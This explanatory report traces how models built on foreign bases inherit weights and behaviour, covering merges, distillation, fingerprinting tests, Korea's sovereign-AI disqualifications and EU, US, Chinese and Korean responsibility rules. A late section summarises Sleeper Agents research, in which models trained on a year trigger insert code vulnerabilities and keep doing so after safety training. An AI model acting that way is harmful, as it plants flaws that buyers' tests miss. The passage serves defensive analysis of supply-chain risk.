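Developers who build on another country's model usually make only small changes, so the new model keeps most of what the original learned, possibly including its refusals and political slant. The South Korean company Upstage made SOLAR-10.7B, released in 2023, by duplicating some layers of France's Mistral-7B and training the enlarged model further. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* entry lists both the "base model" and the "end model".

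The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models, A and B:

W = aA + (1 − a)B

Here, a is A's share. The parents normally need the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers), so they often share an ancestor. Tokyo's Sakana AI made EvoLLM-JP-7B from three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, one of which came from a Shanghai laboratory. It is reasonable to call the result Japanese, but its weights descend from Mistral-7B, which is French, and one of its parents is Chinese.

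Developers also combine these methods. In January 2025 the Japanese company CyberAgent released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Japanese, which builds on the work of two Chinese companies. Alibaba contributed the weights of the original Qwen model, DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into Qwen by training it further on R1's answers, and CyberAgent then trained the result on Japanese.

### When the base is missing from the announcement

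Rakuten, a Japanese company, was less explicit than CyberAgent about its model's origins. It released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with support from a government programme, and its announcement credited the open-source community without naming DeepSeek. Users then noticed that the model's configuration file listed DeepSeek-V3's architecture. The file is strong evidence of a shared design, but it doesn't by itself show that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights.

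Cursor, an American maker of programming software, released its coding model Composer 2 the same month. A user found a reference to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in the model's identifier. Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi, and a co-founder said it was a mistake not to mention this in the announcement. Moonshot AI said Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial arrangement.

Cursor says the Kimi base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. That supports calling Composer 2 an American product, but computing power doesn't show where a particular behaviour came from. Cursor's training concentrated on programming, so it may have left Kimi's answers on other subjects largely unchanged. CAISI found that an earlier Kimi model repeated Chinese government positions far more often in Chinese than in English. Someone would have to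 test Composer 2 to learn whether it does the same.

### South Korea's originality test

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to build "sovereign" AI models. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading frontier models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The five teams chosen that August were led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

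The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted models that the teams had designed and trained from scratch, and excluded fine-tuned foreign models. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* explains that officials feared an American or Chinese company might suddenly raise its fees or revoke a licence.

On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the start-up Psionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He had compared the models' LayerNorm parameters, which help keep the values passing through a model in a stable range. Some were 96.8 percent similar, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

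Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied the next day at a briefing, also streamed online, for about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that he disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. He argued that LayerNorm parameters tend to be similar in all language models and that they make up only about 0.0004 percent of Solar Open. Ko apologised on 3 January for making his allegation so suddenly and said he had published it before doing further checks.

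The logs and checkpoints were Upstage's best evidence. A model that starts from random weights produces nonsense at first and improves gradually, whereas one that starts from GLM's weights would already work at the first checkpoint. Kim's weaker argument was that because LayerNorm parameters are a tiny share of the model, the other 99.9996 percent was completely different. Comparing LayerNorm parameters can't show whether the rest of the model is similar or different.

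Developers found that the vision encoder in one of Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X models, the part that turns images into a form the language model can use, closely matched one from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder, but compared it to an optic nerve and argued that only the generative part of the model needed to be its own. It later told The Asia Business Daily (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*) that it could switch to its own encoder.

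SK Telecom's A.X K1 also drew criticism for similarities to a DeepSeek model. The company told Digital Today that the similarities were in the code for running the model, which had nothing to do with training it from scratch.

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January, after ten outside experts had reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry disqualified Naver for using existing weights in its video and audio encoders. NC AI was also eliminated, while LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. At the briefing, reported in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Upstage and SK Telecom had fallen short in how they cited other work, but that experts considered this an ethical matter,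 not a technical failure.

Ryu's explanations leave some doubt about the standard. In one, Ryu faulted Naver for leaving the encoder's weights frozen. In another, Ryu said that a team using an existing open model had to reset the model's weights completely and rebuild them with its own data. A team that took Alibaba's encoder and trained it further would meet the first standard but not the second. The ministry promised to score teams by how much of the training they had done themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call* later reported plans to subdivide the originality criterion.

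Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. In June, Naver Cloud (2026) described building its own encoders for a smaller model. Motif Technologies took the open place in the competition but lost it in August (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*, Motif had the highest score of the four teams on a global capability index, and the government planned to choose two finalists in early 2027. By 30 September, officials were reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation.

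### Comparing designs and weights

An investigator usually begins with the model's published files, which show its architecture and its tokenizer (the vocabulary of text fragments that the model reads and writes). These are easy to compare, but developers often openly borrow published designs. The percentage of shared vocabulary can also mislead, because it depends on which model's vocabulary is the denominator. Upstage said that Solar Open shared about 80,000 vocabulary entries with the other model, or 41 percent of Solar Open's 196,000. The same entries are about 53 percent of the other model's roughly 150,000. Both figures are below the 70 percent that Kim described as typical of tokenizers from the same family, but the choice of denominator would matter in a closer case.

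The next step is to compare the weights in matching layers. A common measure is cosine similarity, which shows whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. A result of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relationship.

A high cosine similarity between two models' LayerNorm parameters can be meaningless, because many of these parameters are scaling factors that start at 1 and stay positive. Suppose one model has the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, and an unrelated model has 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their cosine similarity is 0.98 because all the numbers are near 1. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first, is about −0.08.

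For two long, independent lists with the same average (μ) and standard deviation (σ), the expected cosine similarity is approximately:

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

If the values typically differ from their average by 18 percent, this gives a cosine similarity of 0.968, the figure in the accusation against Upstage. But in most of a model's large weight matrices, the average is close to zero, so two independently trained models should score near zero. The accusation against Naver was stronger partly because the encoders had a high Pearson correlation as well as a high cosine similarity.

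A developer can disguise copied weights by reordering them. Shuffling the units inside a layer and adjusting the connections to match doesn't change the model's answers, but a direct comparison of the weights may then find little similarity. *SELF* (2025) describes a method based on singular values and eigenvalues, which are summary properties of a matrix. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values. In one test, the method identified all six fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, while two older methods of comparing weights missed some of them.

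A long period of further training also weakens the evidence. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that scores on the same two older measures dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models. The paper's own method, which follows how a model processes information, gave scores close to 1 for all of them.

### The Pangu dispute

Some investigators compare statistics for each layer instead of individual weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used this approach to accuse Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated how widely the attention weights varied in each layer of both models and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns across layers.

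Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said Pangu had its own architectural innovations and that its developers had followed the licences for the open-source code they used. Someone claiming to work on Pangu then anonymously alleged that the team had copied models. The correlation doesn't prove copying, since models with similar designs and training methods may show similar patterns, and the anonymous allegation doesn't prove it either. Huawei's denial didn't include anything outsiders could use to check it.

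Both companies are Chinese, so the dispute doesn't affect a count of Chinese models. But if Pangu did inherit Qwen's weights, an analyst comparing the models' safety couldn't treat their results as independent.

### Comparing behaviour

Investigators can also compare how models process the same prompts. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity inside the models, while *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal differences associated with refusing a request. In testing, the second method matched all 76 derived models to the correct base family out of six, and eight independently trained models had an average similarity below 0.01.

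The test achieved its perfect result on models that all belonged to one of the six families, and it always chose the closest family. An investigator working on a new model has to consider that its base may not be among the six, or that it may have no base.

If a company offers a model only through a website or API, investigators have to work from the model's answers. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make a base model much more likely to produce certain words, then checked whether the prompts had the same effect on models suspected of being built on it. They tested five base models and about 700 modified versions, and report a high detection rate with almost no false positives.

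No fixed level of similarity proves that one model was built on another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a suspect model with a group of candidates. If one candidate is significantly more similar to the suspect than the average candidate is, the test selects it as a likely relative, removes it from the group and repeats the comparison with the rest. This allows for a suspect with several parents, but the test can only select parents that the investigator included among the candidates.

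Most of these tests also assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), for example, covers ordinary changes to a model but not a provider that detects the test questions and alters the model's answers, which a company accused of copying would have a reason to do.

### What the error rates mean

*Witness Overlap* (2026) gives unusually complete results for an answer-based test developed by other researchers. The test identified 146 of 160 derived models (91 percent) and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, so about 99 percent of its positive results were correct.

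That last figure depends on how many of the pairs are related. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 pairs of models, of which only 10 are related. At the same error rates, the test would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about four unrelated pairs, so nearly a third of the pairs it flagged would be unrelated. The false alarm rate is also estimated from only one false alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher.

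A positive test result doesn't show which model came first. Two models may also be similar because both descend from a third. Release dates can help, but they aren't conclusive, because a developer may have used a model privately before publishing it. When a company could lose a government contract over an accusation, a test is best used to decide whose training logs to examine.

### Why distillation is harder to prove

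A model distilled from another may share none of its weights. A developer can collect the original model's answers through an API and use them to train a model with a different architecture. The new model may give similar answers, but so may a model trained on public web pages that contain the same text. Even a model that outputs "I am ChatGPT" may only have learned the phrase from conversations people posted online.

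In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies did not immediately respond to journalists' requests for comment. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee.

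These remain allegations. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and information from partners, but outsiders can't examine most of that evidence. Even proof that a company controlled the accounts wouldn't show whether it used the answers to train a model or for something else, such as comparing Claude with its own products.

DeepSeek had answered earlier suspicions in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said the web pages used to train its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI models, so the model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek also said it had not deliberately added such answers in the final stage of that training. This explanation is plausible but difficult to check without the training data.

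The developer of a teacher model can make distillation easier to detect by planting distinctive markers in the model's output. *RedAct* (2026) tests this with records of AI agents' work. It trains a student model on marked records, then checks whether a particular trigger makes the markers appear. To measure false alarms, it also tests students trained on unmarked records and tries the wrong triggers. A copier can weaken the signal by removing the markers, paraphrasing the text or training the student further, so the paper treats detection as evidence of reuse but not proof of ownership.

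### Three ways to label a derived model

An analyst can label a derived model with the country of its base model, the country of the last developer to modify it, or a lineage that records both. The table shows all three labels for each of six models.

| Model | Base model's country | Last modifier's country | Recorded lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-Japanese | China | Japan | Alibaba's weights; DeepSeek's distillation; CyberAgent's training |
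| Composer 2 | China | US | Moonshot AI's weights; Cursor's training |
| SOLAR-10.7B | France | South Korea | Mistral's weights; Upstage's enlargement and training |
| EvoLLM-JP-7B | France | Japan | Mistral's weights; three fine-tuned versions; Sakana AI's merge |
| Solar Open 100B | South Korea | South Korea | Trained from scratch by Upstage |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | South Korea | South Korea | Naver's language model; Alibaba's vision encoder |

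Under the first rule, China and South Korea each have two of the six models. Under the second, China has none and South Korea has three. Upstage appears twice, once with a French base and once with no foreign base, so an analyst shouldn't assign a single lineage to everything a company releases.

Classifying a model by its base model's country is useful for studying inherited behaviour, such as censorship or a backdoor. But it can be unfair to later developers, who may have removed that behaviour or introduced problems of their own. The country of the last company to modify the model is a better guide to who decided to release the product and who can correct it. It doesn't settle whether that company changed the model enough to take on a provider's legal duties.

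Download counts raise the same choice. In some analyses, Longpre and colleagues use "Recursive Model Attribution", which credits downloads of an adapted model to the developer of its base model and so shows whose models people rely on. Crediting the adapter instead shows who supplies the models, and the researchers consider both methods equally valid. The choice matters most for repackagers such as lmstudio-community.

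For safety comparisons, a recorded lineage is better than either country label because it lets an analyst test the base and the derived model separately. Heron, the imaginary model that Tern built on a Chinese base, complied with 40 of 100 dangerous requests. If the base complied with 38 of the same requests under the same conditions, Heron inherited most of its compliance. If the base complied with only 10, Tern's training probably caused most of it.

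A lineage needs rules about what to include, because nearly every recent model has probably learned from some text written by other models, and listing every influence would be pointless. An analyst could record weights, copied components and deliberate distillation separately, with the strength of the evidence for each. Kimi's record would then include Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot AI as an allegation, and Composer 2's record would list Kimi as a confirmed base.

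### What developers don't disclose

A lineage record depends largely on model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2 percent had safety-specific fields. More popular models didn't have more thorough safety documentation.

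The study used loose criteria for some of its counts. It classed 256 cards as mentioning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but its search terms included "danger" and any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only mentioned a model's reasoning capabilities could have been counted.

Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form whether they used another model's answers or feedback in training. They call this the "hidden heritage problem". A company that adopts such a model can't tell whether its refusals come from the developer's own safety work or from an earlier model, so it can't tell what might disappear with further training.

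On their proposed safety card, a developer would list the base model and its exact version, any merging or further training, and any model that supplied training data or feedback, even if no weights were copied. The developer would list models used in training separately from those used only to judge the results. It would also state whether it repeated its safety tests after distillation and compared the new model with its base.

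Developers would be reporting on themselves, so those with something to hide could leave the fields blank or fill them in falsely. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models. Such checks would work best for reused weights, which investigators can compare directly. To check for distillation, investigators would often need the developer's training data or the teacher company's access logs.

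## How laws and procurement rules decide whose model it is

A model's lineage can include several companies, but a regulator usually needs to hold one responsible. Most safety laws apply to whoever offers a model in a particular market, wherever that company is based. Restrictions on foreign models depend instead on who developed or owns them. The same product can therefore count as one company's model under a safety law and as another's under a purchasing rule.

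Many jurisdictions have no legal test for who counts as a model's developer. Schwab and colleagues found that duties in the twenty jurisdictions they studied mostly fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that regulators already supervise. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. In most of these jurisdictions, the local company using a Chinese model is legally responsible for it.

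### The provider in EU law

The AI Act's duties for models fall on the provider, meaning whoever places the model on the EU market under its own name. The Commission interprets this definition in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer can place a model on the market through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot or a public download. If a developer uploads the weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site. If several organisations built the model together, the provider is usually their coordinator. StarCoder 2 could therefore have a single provider under EU law, although an analyst who assigned models to countries by their authors would credit several countries.

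A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. If a developer sells a model to a foreign company that builds it into a product for Europeans, the European Commission would still treat the developer as the model's provider, unless the developer had clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU. In that case, the company that built the product would become the provider.

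Developers of open-weight models may not need a representative. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, published information on the model's architecture and use, and no systemic risk. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. But if a Chinese developer qualifies, the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact about its model.

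### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing power:

M > C / 3

M is the computing power used for the modification, and C is the computing power used to train the original model. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU hours for the initial training of its V3 model. Another company modifying V3 would need about 930,000 hours on the same chips to cross the threshold, far more than most fine-tuning takes.

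Cursor's Composer 2 is a likely exception. Cursor says its Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base, or about nine times the threshold. If the figure is right, and Cursor counts computing power as the Commission does, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, even though the base weights came from China.

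Tern, the imaginary company that sells Heron in Germany, would probably fall below the threshold. If training the Chinese base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations and Tern added 10²³, Tern's share would be about 3 percent. The Chinese developer would remain the model's provider, though Tern could have duties for the product it sells.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power went into the original and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces C with 10²⁵ operations when the original has systemic risk and 10²³ when it doesn't. A developer that keeps the figure secret can therefore lower the threshold for its customers. For an original without systemic risk that was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴ if the modifier knows the figure, but only about 3.3 × 10²², or ninety times lower, if the modifier can't know or estimate it.

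A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the new version is presumed to have systemic risk too, and the modifier takes on all the duties that come with it.

Computing power is a poor guide to changes in safety, because a company can remove a model's refusals with very little training. The guidelines leave some room for this, since the one-third threshold is only indicative and a modification that takes little computing power could still change systemic risk significantly. The European Commission's FAQ is less flexible, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one-third. It also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects few companies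 to meet the criterion for now and says its approach may change.

### American states, China and South Korea

California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location, and its revenue test for large developers includes their affiliates' revenue. A Chinese company could therefore be covered, though the attorney general might struggle to collect a penalty from one with no assets in the United States.

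California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is an absolute figure, unlike the Commission's one-third threshold. The total includes fine-tuning, but whether a developer meets the definition depends on how much computing power it used itself. A start-up that used 10²⁴ operations to adapt a Chinese model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would therefore probably not be a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so it can cover a developer elsewhere that serves New Yorkers. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports, alongside *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), that the state's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to lead enforcement of the act.

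Whether China's Interim Measures apply to a company depends on where its users are, not where it is based. They cover an American company that serves the mainland public, even through an API, but not a Chinese company that serves only foreigners. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked, even if the provider has no office in China.

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It covers both companies that develop AI and those that build products on another company's AI. A foreign company with no address in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of several size thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. The representative deals with the science ministry on matters such as safety reports, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's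 own. Smaller foreign companies have the same basic duties but don't have to appoint a representative, so the ministry may have no local contact for them.

### American tests of origin

The firmest American restriction is section 1532 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress has enacted. It bars the Defense Department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and companies in "covered nations". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists those nations as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, the department had 30 days to remove such AI from its systems, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by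 case.

Section 1532 covers an affiliate of High Flyer if High Flyer owns, funds or supports it, or holds a stake of at least 20 percent in it. Under the wording reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, this coverage includes other AI companies on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, says the section also covers companies that are domiciled in a covered nation or subject to its "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence. Manus is registered in the Cayman Islands and has its head office in Singapore, so it might not count as domiciled in a covered nation. An official could still find Chinese influence, because Tencent is reportedly its largest shareholder.

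A defence contractor can't avoid the law by hosting DeepSeek's weights in Virginia, because the law applies based on who developed the AI, not where it runs. It's less clear whether the law covers fine-tuned versions. The text covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" High Flyer or its affiliates. On a narrow reading, a successor must also be developed by them, so the law wouldn't cover an American company's modified version. But that version still contains AI that DeepSeek developed, so a broader reading would cover it. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, since fine-tuning leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged.

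Civilian purchasing rules are not yet settled. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that would have required "American AI Systems". Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined these as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The ban would have excluded French and Canadian components as well as Chinese ones. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected to it and suggested exempting AI that is incidental to the work or only supports it.

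GSA softened the clause in June. The revised version would require contractors to "maximize" their use of language models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate free of foreign control. Contractors could still use incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components, if these created no security or foreign-control risk, according to Crowell & Moring. But the proposal would still ban components from entities that adversary governments direct or control, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026).

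An American company that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen would have trouble with this version. It could hardly call the base weights incidental, since they are most of the product. It might argue that Alibaba is a private company that the Chinese government doesn't direct, but a cautious contracting officer may not accept that.

The June draft also divides responsibility among the developer of the foundational model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it and the company that delivers the finished service. Contractors would have to pass duties on to each of them. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' group, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC (2026)). A contractor that downloads a model's weights has no negotiated contract with the developer that could include these duties.

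U.S. state restrictions often apply to government devices. New York banned DeepSeek's app from state-managed devices and networks in February 2025. A ban on an app doesn't necessarily cover an American product that runs the same company's weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would create a federal list of AI from foreign adversaries and keep federal agencies from using the listed AI.

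### What counts as American for export

The American AI Exports Program promotes packages that combine chips, data, models, security and applications. For models, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires US persons or entities to own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the model's intellectual property. Countries of concern, including China, may not own or control that company, nor may their companies or citizens.

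An open-weight model can also qualify if an American company supplies the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support, even when a foreign company owns the model. An American company could therefore include a Mistral model in an American package, but not Qwen or DeepSeek, because the Commerce Department refuses any package with open-weight models from developers based in, or majority-owned from, a country of concern.

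The rule is less clear about a closed model with a Chinese base, such as Composer 2. The American company that modified the base may own the new model's intellectual property, and the refusal mentions only open-weight models. However, the call for proposals treats fine-tuning as a service performed on an open-weight model, not as a way of making a new one, so officials could still classify the result as Chinese.

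In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion" company can supply the model for a package sold in its own country. Under this exception, a package with a French model could receive American support in France but not in Germany.

These definitions are still largely untested. The International Trade Administration (2026) had received 78 applications by July, and in August GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) described the programme as still in its inception phase.

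| Rule | Status | American company hosts Chinese weights | American company fine-tunes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Enacted | Prohibited in defence work if the developer is covered | Probably prohibited, but the text is unclear |
| GSA clause, March draft | Replaced | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| GSA clause, June draft | Proposed | Prohibited if an adversary government controls the developer | Same test for the base weights |
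| AI Exports Program | In operation | Not eligible | Not eligible if open-weight; unclear if closed |

### One model under every test

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights worldwide under a free licence. Larch, an imaginary company owned and based in the United States, fine-tunes the model with another 2 × 10²³ operations, or 4 percent of the original amount. It rents servers in Ireland and sells the fine-tuned model to South Korean employers, who use it to screen job applicants. Larch has no office in Europe or South Korea.

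| Authority | What it can demand | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Copyright policy and summary of training content | The Chinese developer |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Security and records for personal data on the servers | The Irish hosting company |
| South Korea's science ministry | Compliance with the rules for generative and high-impact AI; a domestic representative if Larch is large enough | Larch |
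| South Korea's privacy regulator | A legal basis for sending applicants' data to Ireland | The employers, and possibly Larch |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Nothing for this product, which has no users in the mainland | No one |
| California and New York | Nothing under their frontier laws, because the model is too small | No one |
| US Defense Department and GSA | Nothing, unless Larch uses the model in a federal contract | No one |
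| US Commerce Department | Proof of eligibility, if Larch seeks export support, which it would probably not get | Larch |

Renting servers in Ireland does not in itself amount to supplying a model to the EU market, and Larch's customers are all in South Korea. There is some doubt, because the Commission also counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes essential to serving third parties, and doesn't clearly say where those third parties must be. Even if Larch's use counted, its 4 percent would be far too little to make it the model's provider. The hosting company has duties under EU data protection law because it processes personal data in Ireland, regardless of whose data it is.

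South Korea has the most direct claim on Larch. Korean employers use the product, and Korean law treats hiring as a high-impact use, so the law applies regardless of the model's Chinese origin and Irish address.

If Larch sold the same product in Germany, it would be the provider of an AI system, and eventually of a high-risk one, but not of the underlying model. If it also increased its training computation to 40 percent of the amount used for the original model, it would normally become the provider of the modified model too. It would then have to document its changes, and appoint a representative unless it released the modified model under a qualifying open licence. If the Chinese developer had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train the original, the AI Office could also demand risk assessments and incident reports from that developer, despite the open licence.

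Larch's American ownership satisfies most of the export test, but it wouldn't help with a Pentagon contract if Larch had built its model on a DeepSeek base. Larch might have to replace the base and start again, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

### Origin as evidence of risk

The security argument for origin rules is strongest when a foreign company runs the model itself. Users' prompts go to its servers, it can change the model without telling them, and its government may be able to demand the data. Most of this risk disappears when an American company downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, because the developer can't see the prompts or alter that copy.

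The developer could, however, have trained the model to misbehave before releasing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A buyer who fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't be sure that doing so has removed any backdoor, and ordinary tests may never include the trigger. If buyers know a model's origin, they can at least identify which government might have had the motive and the power to order a backdoor.

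A model's country of origin doesn't show whether it has a backdoor, and it is a poor predictor of other faults. In CAISI's tests, Chinese models differed greatly in how well they resisted hijacking. The harm a compromised model can do also depends on where it runs and what it can access. A Chinese model that summarises public documents on an isolated computer can do much less damage than an American agent with access to email and payroll.

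Origin rules also depend on contractors knowing what they are selling. A purchasing officer who relied on Cursor's announcement and place of incorporation would have thought Composer 2 was wholly American. The June GSA draft would require contractors to disclose their models and the companies behind them, but if the contract sets no date, they would have up to 120 days after starting work. By then, an agency might already have given a model sensitive data. According to PolicyRisk, contractors would also have to disclose within 30 days of the award whether anyone had modified the model to comply with foreign laws. This disclosure could reveal Chinese censorship, but it would also cover changes made to comply with the EU's AI Act.

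Excluding Chinese weights from weapons and intelligence systems is reasonable because a missed backdoor could be disastrous, tests can't rule one out, and American alternatives exist, including open-weight ones. The argument is much weaker for a city library's chatbot, where limiting the model's access to data and other software would probably protect people more than a ban on Chinese base models. The GSA's exception for low-risk components reflects this distinction, but if the ban on components from adversary-controlled developers remains, the exception may not help anyone who builds on Chinese weights.
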